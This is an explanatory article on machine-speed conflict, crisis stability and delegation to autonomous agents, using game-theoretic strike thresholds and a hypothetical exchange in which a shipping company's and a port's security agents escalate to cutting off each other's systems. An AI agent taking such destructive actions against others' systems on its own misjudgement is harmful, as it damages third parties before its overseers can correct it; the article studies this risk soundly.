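# Machine-speed conflict and crisis stability when many actors hold autonomous agents

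## What machine-speed conflict is and why the number of holders matters

Machine-speed conflict is conflict in which automated systems on opposing sides act and respond faster than the people responsible for them can follow. Its study draws on nuclear strategy, computer security and research on how AI systems behave in groups. The main concern is that a dispute could escalate into a serious conflict through a series of automatic responses that nobody chose. Strategists first raised this concern about rival militaries with autonomous weapons. By late 2026, companies and private groups can also run AI systems capable enough to raise the same concern, and most of these actors have no treaty or hotline between them.

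In a hypothetical exchange of this kind, a shipping company and a port authority each use a software agent to guard their network. One night, after installing a security update, the company's agent checks which outside machines can still reach its servers, including the port's. The port's agent classifies the check as preparation for a break-in and sends a probe to identify the machine it came from. The company's agent classifies the probe as a break-in, so it cancels the port's access and shuts the connection that supplies the port with cargo lists. The port's agent detects an outage right after what it took to be a hostile scan, a pattern its instructions describe as the start of an attack. It disables the company's scheduling system while it still has access. The whole exchange takes nine seconds. When engineers on each side read their own logs, the other side appears to have moved first.

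Each agent made a plausible guess from what it could observe and then used powers its owner had given it, without malfunctioning or disobeying. The number of parties matters even in a case this small. If the port had only one possible adversary, it would at least know whom to call. But on an open network, a criminal group could have routed the first check through the shipping company's machines. The port's agent would then have retaliated against the wrong organisation, and nothing in its records would have shown the mistake.

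*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a military counterpart in which two swarms of armed drones face each other at close range during a political crisis. The software on each side has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, and it could start the shooting if it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Neither side can test the encounter beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

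### The basic terms

A *holder* is a state, company, group or person that runs capable autonomous agents on its own authority. An *autonomous agent* is a software or weapon system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Delegation* means giving a machine the authority to act in this way.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) distinguishes three levels of authority a machine can have. It may stop and wait for approval (a human "in the loop"), carry on unless a supervisor halts it ("on the loop"), or act without anyone being able to supervise or halt it in time ("out of the loop"). He measures a system's risk by the damage it could do before a person can correct it. That depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes, including the time a supervisor needs to notice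 a problem.

*Machine speed* is a pace at which actions and replies follow one another faster than a responsible person can review them. The threshold depends on who is reviewing, so forty actions a minute may be too many for one night-shift analyst but manageable for a staff of fifty. At machine speed, a person who is officially on the loop is out of it in practice. Scharre compares human supervisors of high-speed trading to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car, who has a steering wheel but is effectively a passenger. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on the military value of operating at "machine speed", which lets a force act again before its opponent has finished responding to the last move.

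*Escalation* is a rise in the level of a conflict. It is *accidental* when an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act causes it, and *inadvertent* when a deliberate act causes it through an effect on the other side that nobody foresaw. The port's agent made an error when it took a routine check for reconnaissance. The company's policy of cutting off anyone who probes its network was deliberate, but its managers had not considered how a port would respond when the cargo lists stopped.

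*Crisis stability* is the condition in which no side in a crisis gains by attacking first out of fear that it will be attacked. The concept comes from nuclear strategy, but it also applies to crises without nuclear weapons and to those with more than two sides. Horowitz describes the broader idea of strategic stability as a condition in which none of two or more countries sees a need to start or escalate a war unless it has deliberately chosen one. Under this definition, a government can still start a war because it believes its core interests leave it no other course, but stability prevents wars that start because each side fears being attacked first.

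Deterrence, by contrast, is the effort to persuade an opponent that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Two states can deter each other for decades and still lack crisis stability if each would lose most of its weapons to a surprise attack. Neither has a reason to attack on an ordinary day, but when each believes the other is about to attack, waiting may look worse than striking first.

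Arms-race stability concerns what holders build over years. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition by the US Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to Congress, which calls a deployment destabilising if it is likely to provoke a reply in kind that leads the first side to deploy even more. The two kinds of stability affect each other. The Cold War arms race produced missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and these raised fears of a first strike during any crisis. A rush to buy faster autonomous agents would be an arms-race problem, while what those agents did to each other in a crisis would be a matter of crisis stability.

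### Decision speed and weapon speed

How quickly a side decides is different from how quickly its weapons arrive, though discussions of fast warfare often mix up the two. Let F be the time from a weapon's launch to its impact, D the time the defender needs to detect and identify it, and R the time needed to carry out a reply. If the defender wants to reply before impact, the time left for people to think is F − D − R.

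Faster weapons reduce the time people have to decide by shortening the flight time, F, while faster detection increases it by shortening the detection time, D. Suppose a missile flies for 30 minutes, detection takes eight and sending an order takes five. Leaders then have 17 minutes to decide. Software that cuts detection to two minutes would give them 23. Horowitz likewise argues that recognizing a launch sooner could ease the pressure on a decision-maker and reduce the chance of a hasty strike after a false warning.

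During the Cold War, ballistic missiles took roughly 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, as Altmann and Sauer note, and both superpowers used that time to expose false alarms. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had time to call the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, and he reported a malfunction. Scharre tells the story in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, cites this alarm and a similar Russian one in 1995 as evidence that warnings still need interpreting, which takes time. It cautions that both arose under different technology and do not show that AI will produce such crises.

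At the other extreme, some systems on armoured vehicles destroy an incoming anti-tank rocket within milliseconds, so F is too short for anyone to approve the shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, gives this example and contrasts it with lethal decisions about people or vehicles where time is not critical. For those, it sets a default minimum of five seconds for human review.

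Software agents fall between these cases. Once an agent has access to another holder's system, its command arrives almost instantly, so nearly all the time in the exchange is spent deciding. But a disabled server, unlike a destroyed ship, can often be restored from a backup, so the holders get some of the time to reflect after the act that they lacked before it.

A holder can use the minutes that faster detection saves to reply sooner instead of giving people more time. Horowitz also describes how speed in one kind of fighting can affect another: a country that fears losing a conventional war within hours may adopt plans to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, even though the missiles fly no faster than before.

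### Where the idea came from

The fear of machine-speed conflict draws on the stock market's experience with automated trading. Scharre's 2016 study used the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes, as an example of rival autonomous systems interacting in ways their owners had not anticipated. Regulators could respond by making exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, but in war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he called such a conflict a "flash war" and warned that it would be far worse than a flash crash. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes it as interactions so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control, and asks how anyone would end such a war. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles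 since the 1980s, and he expects this narrow area of machine control to widen gradually over several decades.

Two related terms describe the pace of fighting without implying that anyone has lost control of it. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, wrote about "hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. C4ISRNET (2017) summarised their scenario as swarms of autonomous weapons that fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. In a later talk, *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) treated hyperwar largely as a competitive challenge, in which the United States must reorganise its forces to keep its advantage. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. A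 government could enter either kind of war on purpose, whereas "flash war" implies that nobody intended it.

These writers mostly had opposing militaries in mind. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, start instead from large populations of AI agents that answer to different owners. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market. They list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. One is private information, which was a major cause of the trouble between the port and the shipping company. Both wanted a quiet night, but neither agent could see the other's reasons. Other conditions include network effects, where a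 small change in one agent alters the behaviour of the whole group, and feedback between systems that adapt to one another.

Their argument implies that making each agent faithful to its own owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. An error rate that is acceptable in one system can also compound when that system's output becomes the next system's input. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still test most agents alone, although those agents will soon interact with one another in use.

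### How widely actors hold capable agents

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large state programme, which has kept the number of nuclear powers small. Autonomy in weapons has no comparable bottleneck. Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that it depends mostly on software, which people can copy or steal. They counted ten countries developing remotely controlled armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State had already used armed drones.

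Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, have lowered the barrier further. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, Smalley (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, as companies that used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. Any count of holders is a guess, because a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

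The committee's findings on capability bear more directly on conflict. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could, without human help, build complete cyber exploits, which are working programs that break into a system through a flaw. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing time.

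The chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so their evidence should be read with that in mind. A company whose model answers questions about holiday bookings also can't fight anyone unless it gives an agent access to other people's systems and authority to act there. Still, a small firm or a criminal group can clearly now afford to become a holder. The committee also cites public reports that the attacker behind a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn used a freely available Chinese tool running on an open-weight model, so some of these holders already use their agents against other people's systems.

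### Three claims inside one worry

The fear of a flash war contains three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

The claim that speed creates pressure to strike first assumes that holders' agents are vulnerable. If an attack could disable a holder's agents within seconds, waiting for certainty would look dangerous. But a holder that keeps working copies of its agents and data where no attacker can reach them can safely wait, and its opponent gains little by going first. If all holders did this, the pressure to strike first would largely disappear, though a misread scan could still provoke a reply, which could provoke more.

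Accidental escalation requires an error that does serious harm before anyone can check it. Even if agents became so good at telling an attack from a routine scan that such errors almost vanished, a holder could still deliberately strike first, with accurate information, because it expected to lose its capability otherwise. Correct reactions can also escalate. Altmann and Sauer recall that in April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. This did not require either program to malfunction, nor did it require machine speed, since the price climbed over weeks.

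What happened with that textbook is a small example of a *cascade*, a chain of automatic reactions in which each action sets off further actions by others. Whether a cascade grows depends on how many further actions each one sets off on average. If that number is below one, the chain dies out. An error could still wreck a port's computers, and a frightened holder could still launch a damaging first strike, but the harm would tend not to spread beyond the parties directly involved.

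The incentive to strike first and escalation between agents have different remedies. Protected backups weaken the reason to strike first, but they do not stop two agents from escalating in response to each other. An automatic halt, like those stock exchanges use, can interrupt this escalation, but a holder that expects to be attacked has good reason to refuse one.

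## The pressure to strike first

A holder that wants no conflict may still strike first because it fears that a rival is about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem its classic form in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

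### The strike threshold

Schelling treated this as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a simple version, two holders each decide whether to wait or strike, and neither can see the other's decision. One holder's results look like this:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Holder waits | 0 | −b |
| Holder strikes | −a | −c |

If a holder strikes a rival that would have waited, it loses a, the smallest of the three losses, for example through retaliation or lawsuits. A holder that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. If it waits and the rival strikes, it loses b, the largest. If both strike, each loses c, which is less than b because each has disabled some of what the other would have used.

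Let q be the chance, in the holder's estimate, that its rival strikes. By waiting, the holder expects to lose qb. By striking, it expects to lose (1 − q)a + qc. Striking is the smaller loss when

q > a / (a + b − c).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. Schelling wrote the same rule using odds. A player compares q/(1 − q) with a/(b − c), the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake.

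Suppose a is 20, c is 60 and b is 100. The threshold is then one third. A holder that puts the chance of an attack at one half expects to lose 50 by waiting and 40 by striking, so it strikes. If it puts the chance at one fifth, it expects to lose 20 by waiting and 28 by striking, so it waits. The threshold depends heavily on how vulnerable the holder is. If a surprise attack would cause a loss of 140 instead of 100, the threshold drops to one fifth. If protection limits the loss to 65, the threshold rises to four fifths, and the holder can wait through most alarms.

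In Schelling's first model, two rational players' fears of attack did not feed on each other, although it seems natural that they would. He gave each player a basic chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or a mistake, and assumed that both players knew these figures. The risk of attack then either stayed at its basic level or jumped to certainty. In his example, a player would strike if the chance of the other attacking was above one half. When each player's basic chance was 20%, both waited. When one player's was 80%, the other had cause to strike in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, chose to strike as well.

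The spiral returns when the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and with a given system, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that feels threatened will usually accept weaker evidence of an attack. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Suppose each side's risk of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point its rival's risk rises. If something raises one side's risk by three points, the responses that follow bring that side's total increase to four points. If each side instead adds more than a full point for every point its rival adds, both risks keep rising. Schelling noted an exception: a rival on high alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake has worse consequences for the attacker, and this can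 outweigh the added fear.

The instructions that tell a software agent what counts as an attack are a warning system of this kind. The port's agent treated a scan followed by an outage as the start of an attack, and a nervous manager might tell it to act on the scan alone. The port and the shipping company would both be safer if each required more evidence, but neither could check that the other had kept an agreement to do so. Schelling saw the same obstacle in military alerts, where much depends on how long a side will wait to be sure, and nobody can inspect that in advance. He suggested that a rich side might benefit from buying its rival a better warning system.

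### When no peaceful bargain holds

In the simple game, the two holders have no dispute, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked when a first-strike advantage would stop two states from settling a real dispute.

Let the disputed prize be worth 1, and let x be the share that state A receives under a peaceful deal, with the rest going to state B. Let p_f be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B attacks first. War costs the two states c_A and c_B, measured in units of the prize. By attacking first, A can expect p_f − c_A, so it will keep to a deal only if x is at least that much. B can expect 1 − p_s − c_B by attacking first, so it will accept no x above p_s + c_B. No peaceful bargain holds when

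p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.4 if it strikes second (p_s), and war costs each side 0.2 of the prize. A needs at least 0.5 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.6, so any split between those figures holds. If p_f rises to 0.8 and p_s falls to 0.3, A needs at least 0.6 but B will concede no more than 0.5, so no split holds. War is still wasteful. If both attacked at once and A had a 55% chance of winning, A would expect 0.35 and B 0.25, so both would prefer a split of 55 to 45. But each could do better than its share by attacking first, and neither could trust the other not to.

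Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains actual wars. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have thought the advantage of attacking first was very large. Yet they had been at peace with the same military technology until then, and worries about the first strike came late in the crisis and competed with the political disadvantages of attacking. Fearon found it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals. If A has a 55% chance of winning no matter who attacks first, any deal giving A a share from 0.35 to 0.75 would hold. If A's chance is 70% when it attacks first and 40% when B does, only shares from 0.5 to 0.6 would hold. Secrecy, bluffing or a prize that is hard to divide can then more easily prevent agreement.

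History also gives some reason for calm. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a 1995 study in which the political scientist Dan Reiter concluded that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. But the political consequences that held governments back may be much milder for an attack on a computer network. If the victim cannot tell who attacked, the attacker escapes most of the retaliation and blame that make up *a*. Cutting *a* from 20 to 5 in the original example lowers the strike threshold from one third to one ninth.

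### When more weapons deter and when they provoke

A large first-strike advantage does not make a crisis unstable by itself. In the simple game, the advantage is b − a, the loss from being struck first minus the loss from striking first, which is 80 with the original figures. If c, the loss when both sides strike at once, rises from 60 to 95, the advantage is still 80. But striking at the same moment as the rival then reduces the holder's loss very little compared with being struck first, so the strike threshold rises from one third to four fifths.

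*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) studies games that are completely stable even though each side would do better by striking first, and concludes that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) gives a condition for complete stability that depends on how likely war must seem before a first strike is worthwhile. For two powers, that threshold is one half. One way to see why is that only one side can strike first, so two well-informed rivals cannot both be right in thinking that the other will probably do so.

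The same figure matters when rivals are less well informed. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008; later a 2010 journal article) shows that when both sides know exactly what peace is worth, it can last if neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. In the simple game, this means a must be above zero. But when each side has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth, peace lasts only if a is greater than b − c, which is the same as a strike threshold above one half. This stricter condition still applies when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate.

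The reason is clearest for a side whose estimate falls right on the border between waiting and striking. Its rival's estimate is about equally likely to fall above or below that border, so it must put q at about one half. If its strike threshold is below one half, it strikes. This moves the border, so a side with a slightly more favourable estimate of peace now faces the same problem. Waiting can give way to striking step by step, although both sides would have preferred peace. With the original figures, a is 20 and b − c is 40, so peace could last between perfectly informed holders but not between slightly uncertain ones. If b is 65, b − c is only 5, and peace could last in both cases.

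More weapons on both sides therefore have two effects. They deter by increasing the attacker's losses, which raises a. They provoke if they increase the losses of a side that waited more than those of a side that also struck, which raises b − c. Suppose new weapons raise a to 30, c to 80 and b to 150. Every outcome except peace is now worse, yet the strike threshold has fallen from about 33% to 30%. With weapons so destructive that the losses are 180, 195 and 200, the threshold is about 97%, because it hardly matters who struck first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this pattern to explain why nuclear weapons may have deterred war while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars.

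Agents that disable computers are probably more like guns, because they can do much more harm to an unprepared victim than to one that has already acted, and they seldom threaten the attacker with ruin. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also found that unequal strength can make peace easier to keep. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by attacking early, provided it keeps enough weapons to be an unattractive target. Cheap and capable models could weaken this effect by narrowing the gap in strength between small and large holders of agents.

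Leaders who know that a small war could turn into a nuclear one can also have a reason to avoid the small war. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the probability of conventional war. But this restraint requires someone to recognise the first step as dangerous and decide against it, which may not happen when the first step is a routine check like the one the shipping company's agent was running.

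### How speed enters

Speed increases the first-strike advantage when an attack can finish before the victim replies. In the simple game, this change raised b from 100 to 140 and lowered the threshold from one third to one fifth. In Fearon's terms, it moves the chances of winning from 0.7 and 0.4 towards 0.8 and 0.3. A fast reply reduces the advantage. If the victim's agents can cut off an intruder within the same second, the victim loses less and the attacker gains less. The pressure to strike first therefore comes from attacks that are fast compared with the defence, and speeding up attack and defence equally need not increase it.

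Speed can also leave no time to check a warning. Suppose that in a crisis, one suspicious event in ten is a real attack. A detector raises the alarm for 90% of real attacks and 10% of harmless events. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is one half, so a holder whose threshold for striking is one third will strike. With a few more minutes, its staff could consult a second, independent detector of the same quality. If the second detector is silent, the chance drops back to one in ten and the holder waits. Without those minutes, half of the holder's strikes hit a rival that was not attacking. Petrov's call to the ground radar stations in 1983 was a check of this kind.

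Automated detection can give a holder more time to decide, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that people may surrender their judgement to a machine in a crisis, a habit known as automation bias. The extra time also helps only if the holder can safely wait. If a real attack would destroy its ability to respond before a second detector reported, the holder may act on the first alarm anyway.

A rival's calculations can raise q further. Suppose a holder thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will attack by mistake. With a threshold of one third, it waits. If faster attacks lower its threshold to one fifth, it strikes. The rival may be well protected, with a threshold of four fifths, but it can work this out too and now expects an attack with near certainty. It also strikes, because it would lose 60 by striking and 65 by waiting. One side's protection does not preserve the peace if the other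 side remains exposed, so a holder has a selfish reason to want its rival to be hard to disable.

These effects can occur separately. A new detector might give a port's staff an extra ten minutes to check an alarm while new attack software makes a successful first strike more damaging. Whether the port then becomes more likely to strike depends on which change is larger.

### What a holder of software agents loses by waiting

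Backup copies of an agent's model, instructions and records make it safer to wait, but the holder still needs time to restore them and computers to run them on. A company whose only data centre is offline may be unable to use even a perfect backup that day. But a company that can move its agents to another provider within an hour has little reason to strike on a doubtful warning.

Backups can encourage a first strike as well as discourage one, because they also protect an aggressor from retaliation. If good backups lower b from 100 to 65 and leave the other losses unchanged, the strike threshold is four fifths. If they also cut the loss from attacking a waiting rival from 20 to 5, the threshold is only one half. Their overall effect depends on whether retaliation would mainly cause damage the attacker can restore from a copy, such as a wiped server, or damage it can't, such as lost customers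 or arrested managers.

An agent's ability to attack also depends on things that a backup can't preserve. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. A *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, loses much of its value once users install a patch. In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons can do harm for a shorter time than other weapons. How long one lasts depends partly on the type of flaw it exploits, the access it needs and its payload, the part that does the damage. Smeets concludes that this short life favours great powers, which can presumably replace what they lose more easily.

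Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, offer a way to calculate when to use such a capability. Its *persistence*, P, is the chance that it survives until the next period if the holder leaves it unused. Its *stealth*, S, is the chance that it survives if the holder uses it. The holder uses it whenever the stakes, s, reach a chosen level T. The value of the capability is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV,

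where G is the average gain from a use and w is a discount on future gains. The first part covers periods in which the holder uses the capability, and the second covers periods in which it waits.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with the roll of a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be any number from one to six. They set w at 0.9 and assume that use halves the chance of survival. With a persistence of only 10%, the holder does best to use the capability at once, however low the stakes. By the same formula, a capability certain to survive unused is worth saving for a roll of four or more. Greater stealth favors earlier use, because the holder is less likely to lose the capability by using it. Waiting makes more sense when the largest stakes are rare. A criminal group that sells stolen card numbers sees much the same stakes every week, so it does best to use what it has as soon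 and for as long as it can.

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so they infer that its persistence was low. It also avoided detection for 17 months. Their model implies that such a weapon would be used early, and apparently it was. This is modest evidence for the model, because they estimated the worm's persistence after the event and did not know its makers' own estimate.

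Figures more than a decade old suggest that some software flaws last a long time. Over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Open-weight models can now build working exploits without human help, which lets many more actors search the same software for flaws. As a result, flaws probably don't last as long as they did, though it is unclear how large the change is.

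The pressure to strike first grows when an attacker does not know who else has the same exploit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* describes sellers who offer the same exploit to several clients. A buyer that does not know who the other buyers are, or how discreet they will be, has a reason to use the exploit before someone else's attack exposes it.

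Expiry also lowers the strike threshold in the simple game. If the holder loses d when both sides wait and its access expires unused, the threshold becomes (a − d) / (a − d + b − c). With the original figures and a d of 10, it falls from one third to one fifth, as much as when the damage from a surprise attack rose to 140. Once d exceeds a, the holder strikes however peaceful it believes its rival to be. A defensive act can create this pressure. If the shipping company schedules a security update for Friday, an intruder with hidden access to its servers must act by Thursday or lose that access. But a holder that never meant to use its access loses almost nothing when it expires, so d is close to zero for most companies that find a flaw by accident.

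At this point the motive has changed from pre-emption to prevention. Strategists call a war *preventive* when a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, and *pre-emptive* when it tries to beat an attack that it thinks is coming. Powell (2006) argues that both can arise from the same mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power undermine any deal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a larger preventive motive, in which a state might go to war to keep an adversary from building AI that matches people at every cognitive task and could let its owner dominate the world. A government could plan such a war for months, so machine speed matters little there, whereas a stolen password may shift power within hours.

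A cyberweapon often stays usable for some time after its first use. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that an attacker can reuse it, against other targets or even the same one, until the victim detects the attack, finds the flaw, analyses the weapon and installs a patch. Expiry can also be useful in bargaining. An article in War on the Rocks describes a state that privately tells its opponent about a flaw in the opponent's system, alongside its demands, giving up one weapon to show that it is serious and capable. This works only if the state has other weapons left, so it would not work for a small group with one good exploit.

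### Which capabilities create the pressure

The pressure to strike first depends on what a capability can hit as well as how long it lasts. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets (2018) uses terms from nuclear strategy to distinguish counterforce cyber capabilities, which target an opponent's means of fighting, from countervalue ones, which target other things it values, such as its economy. Only a counterforce attack directly reduces the opponent's ability to retaliate. An agent that can wipe a rival's agents and their backups therefore puts pressure on that rival to act early. If the agent can only shut down the rival's online shop, the rival can still retaliate afterwards.

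| What a holder has | What it may lose by waiting | Pressure on it to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with tested copies on separate computers | Some hours of work | Low |
| Agents that depend on one data centre or account | Most of its ability to reply | High if its rival can disable that site |
| A stolen password or hidden access | The access, as soon as the rival closes it | High if the holder intends to use it |
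| A flaw that others may also find | The flaw's value once users install a patch | Rises with the number of searchers |
| Many separate ways to retaliate | A few of them | Low |

The same holder can appear in several rows. A military unit might have good backups of its agents and still depend on one stolen password to reach an enemy's air-defence network. Copying the agents would not protect that access, so the unit would need a second way in or a way of retaliating that did not go through the network. Horowitz expects nuclear states that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and the same reasoning applies to a unit with such a fallback.

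Rivals must also know about the protection. If a port keeps its backups secret, the shipping company may still expect it to strike at the first sign of trouble, and may plan to strike first. The port can safely reveal that it has backups and has tested them, as long as it doesn't reveal where they are. It can't reveal that it has a stolen password, because the shipping company would change the password.

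## Why holders hand decisions to machines

Rivals can fight at machine speed only if they have given machines the authority to act. The usual explanation for why they would is that a side that waits for a person to approve each move will lose to a side that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to set off an arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China to build AI more capable than people would speed up the automation of warfare. Leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis, and some might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

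But an agent that acts without approval can start a fight by mistake, which harms its holder along with everyone else. Whether competition forces holders to delegate depends on how that risk compares with the value of speed.

### The delegation game

Suppose two holders each choose between delegating and keeping people in charge. A holder that delegates alone gains g from being faster, and its rival loses l from being slower. If both delegate, neither is faster, so the gain and the loss disappear. Each side that delegates also causes accidents that cost both sides e. One holder's results look like this:

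| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Holder keeps people in charge | 0 | −l − e |
| Holder delegates | g − e | −2e |

If the rival keeps people in charge, the holder benefits from delegating when the harm from its own accidents, e, is less than g. If the rival delegates, the holder will suffer the rival's accidents whatever it chooses, so it benefits from delegating when e is less than l.

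Let g be 3 and l be 5, so that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. The outcome then depends on e:

| Accident cost | Rival keeps people in charge: keep / delegate | Rival delegates: keep / delegate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 2 | 0 / 1 | −7 / −4 | Both delegate and each loses 4 |
| e = 4 | 0 / −1 | −9 / −8 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| e = 6 | 0 / −3 | −11 / −12 | Nobody delegates |

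When accident harm is set at 2, competition forces both holders to delegate decisions to machines. Each holder ignores the harm its accidents do to the other, and both end up worse off than if they had kept people in charge. A promise of restraint would not hold by itself, because either holder could gain 1 by breaking it.

With a cost of 4, a holder that trusts its rival to keep people in charge has no reason to delegate. It delegates only if it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate is above (e − g) / (l − g), which here is one half. Reassurance can therefore work, but it is hard to provide. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how much autonomy a system has, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A navy can show an inspector a person at a console, but this does not prove that the person's approval is necessary.

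Safer agents can increase losses by leading more holders to delegate. If engineers cut the accident loss from 4 to 2, two holders that had trusted each other would both start to delegate, and each would go from losing nothing to losing 4. Holders that were already delegating would benefit, since their losses would fall from 8 to 4.

The pattern also changes if the gain from getting ahead is larger than the loss from falling behind. With g at 5, l at 3 and e at 4, each side wants to delegate only if the other does not, so each has a reason to commit to delegating first.

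### What speed is worth to a military

Recent wars give some idea of how much militaries gain from speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Before 2026, twenty soldiers using it performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

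Those commanders still made the decisions, so the military gained much of this speed without delegating the authority to strike. In the game, g is only the additional gain from no longer requiring a person's approval. That gain could be small when planners are choosing buildings to bomb and large when a ship is shooting at incoming missiles.

The loss from being slower is harder to estimate, and fear can lead holders to overestimate it. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation, reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Fear of a quick defeat can lead leaders to plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. It can also lead them to authorise lower commanders in advance to launch them, in case an attack cuts off communications. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure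 rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, just when a warning most needs careful thought.

Besides the extra time that faster detection can provide, he gives another reason to doubt that this pressure will prevail. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, where an attack on one could endanger the other.

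Horowitz treats a state's confidence that it can retaliate as the most important factor, because a confident state loses less by being slow and its rival gains less by being fast. In the game, if both sides are secure enough to bring g and l down to 1, an accident cost of only 2 stops delegation. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals do. The argument is plausible, but he leaves it to future evidence because states have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear forces.

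AI could itself weaken a government's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might track submarines through narrow seas. Horowitz thinks both would be difficult. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors as well as better batteries and electronics. But a government could hand decisions to machines merely because it believes it might lose its ability to retaliate.

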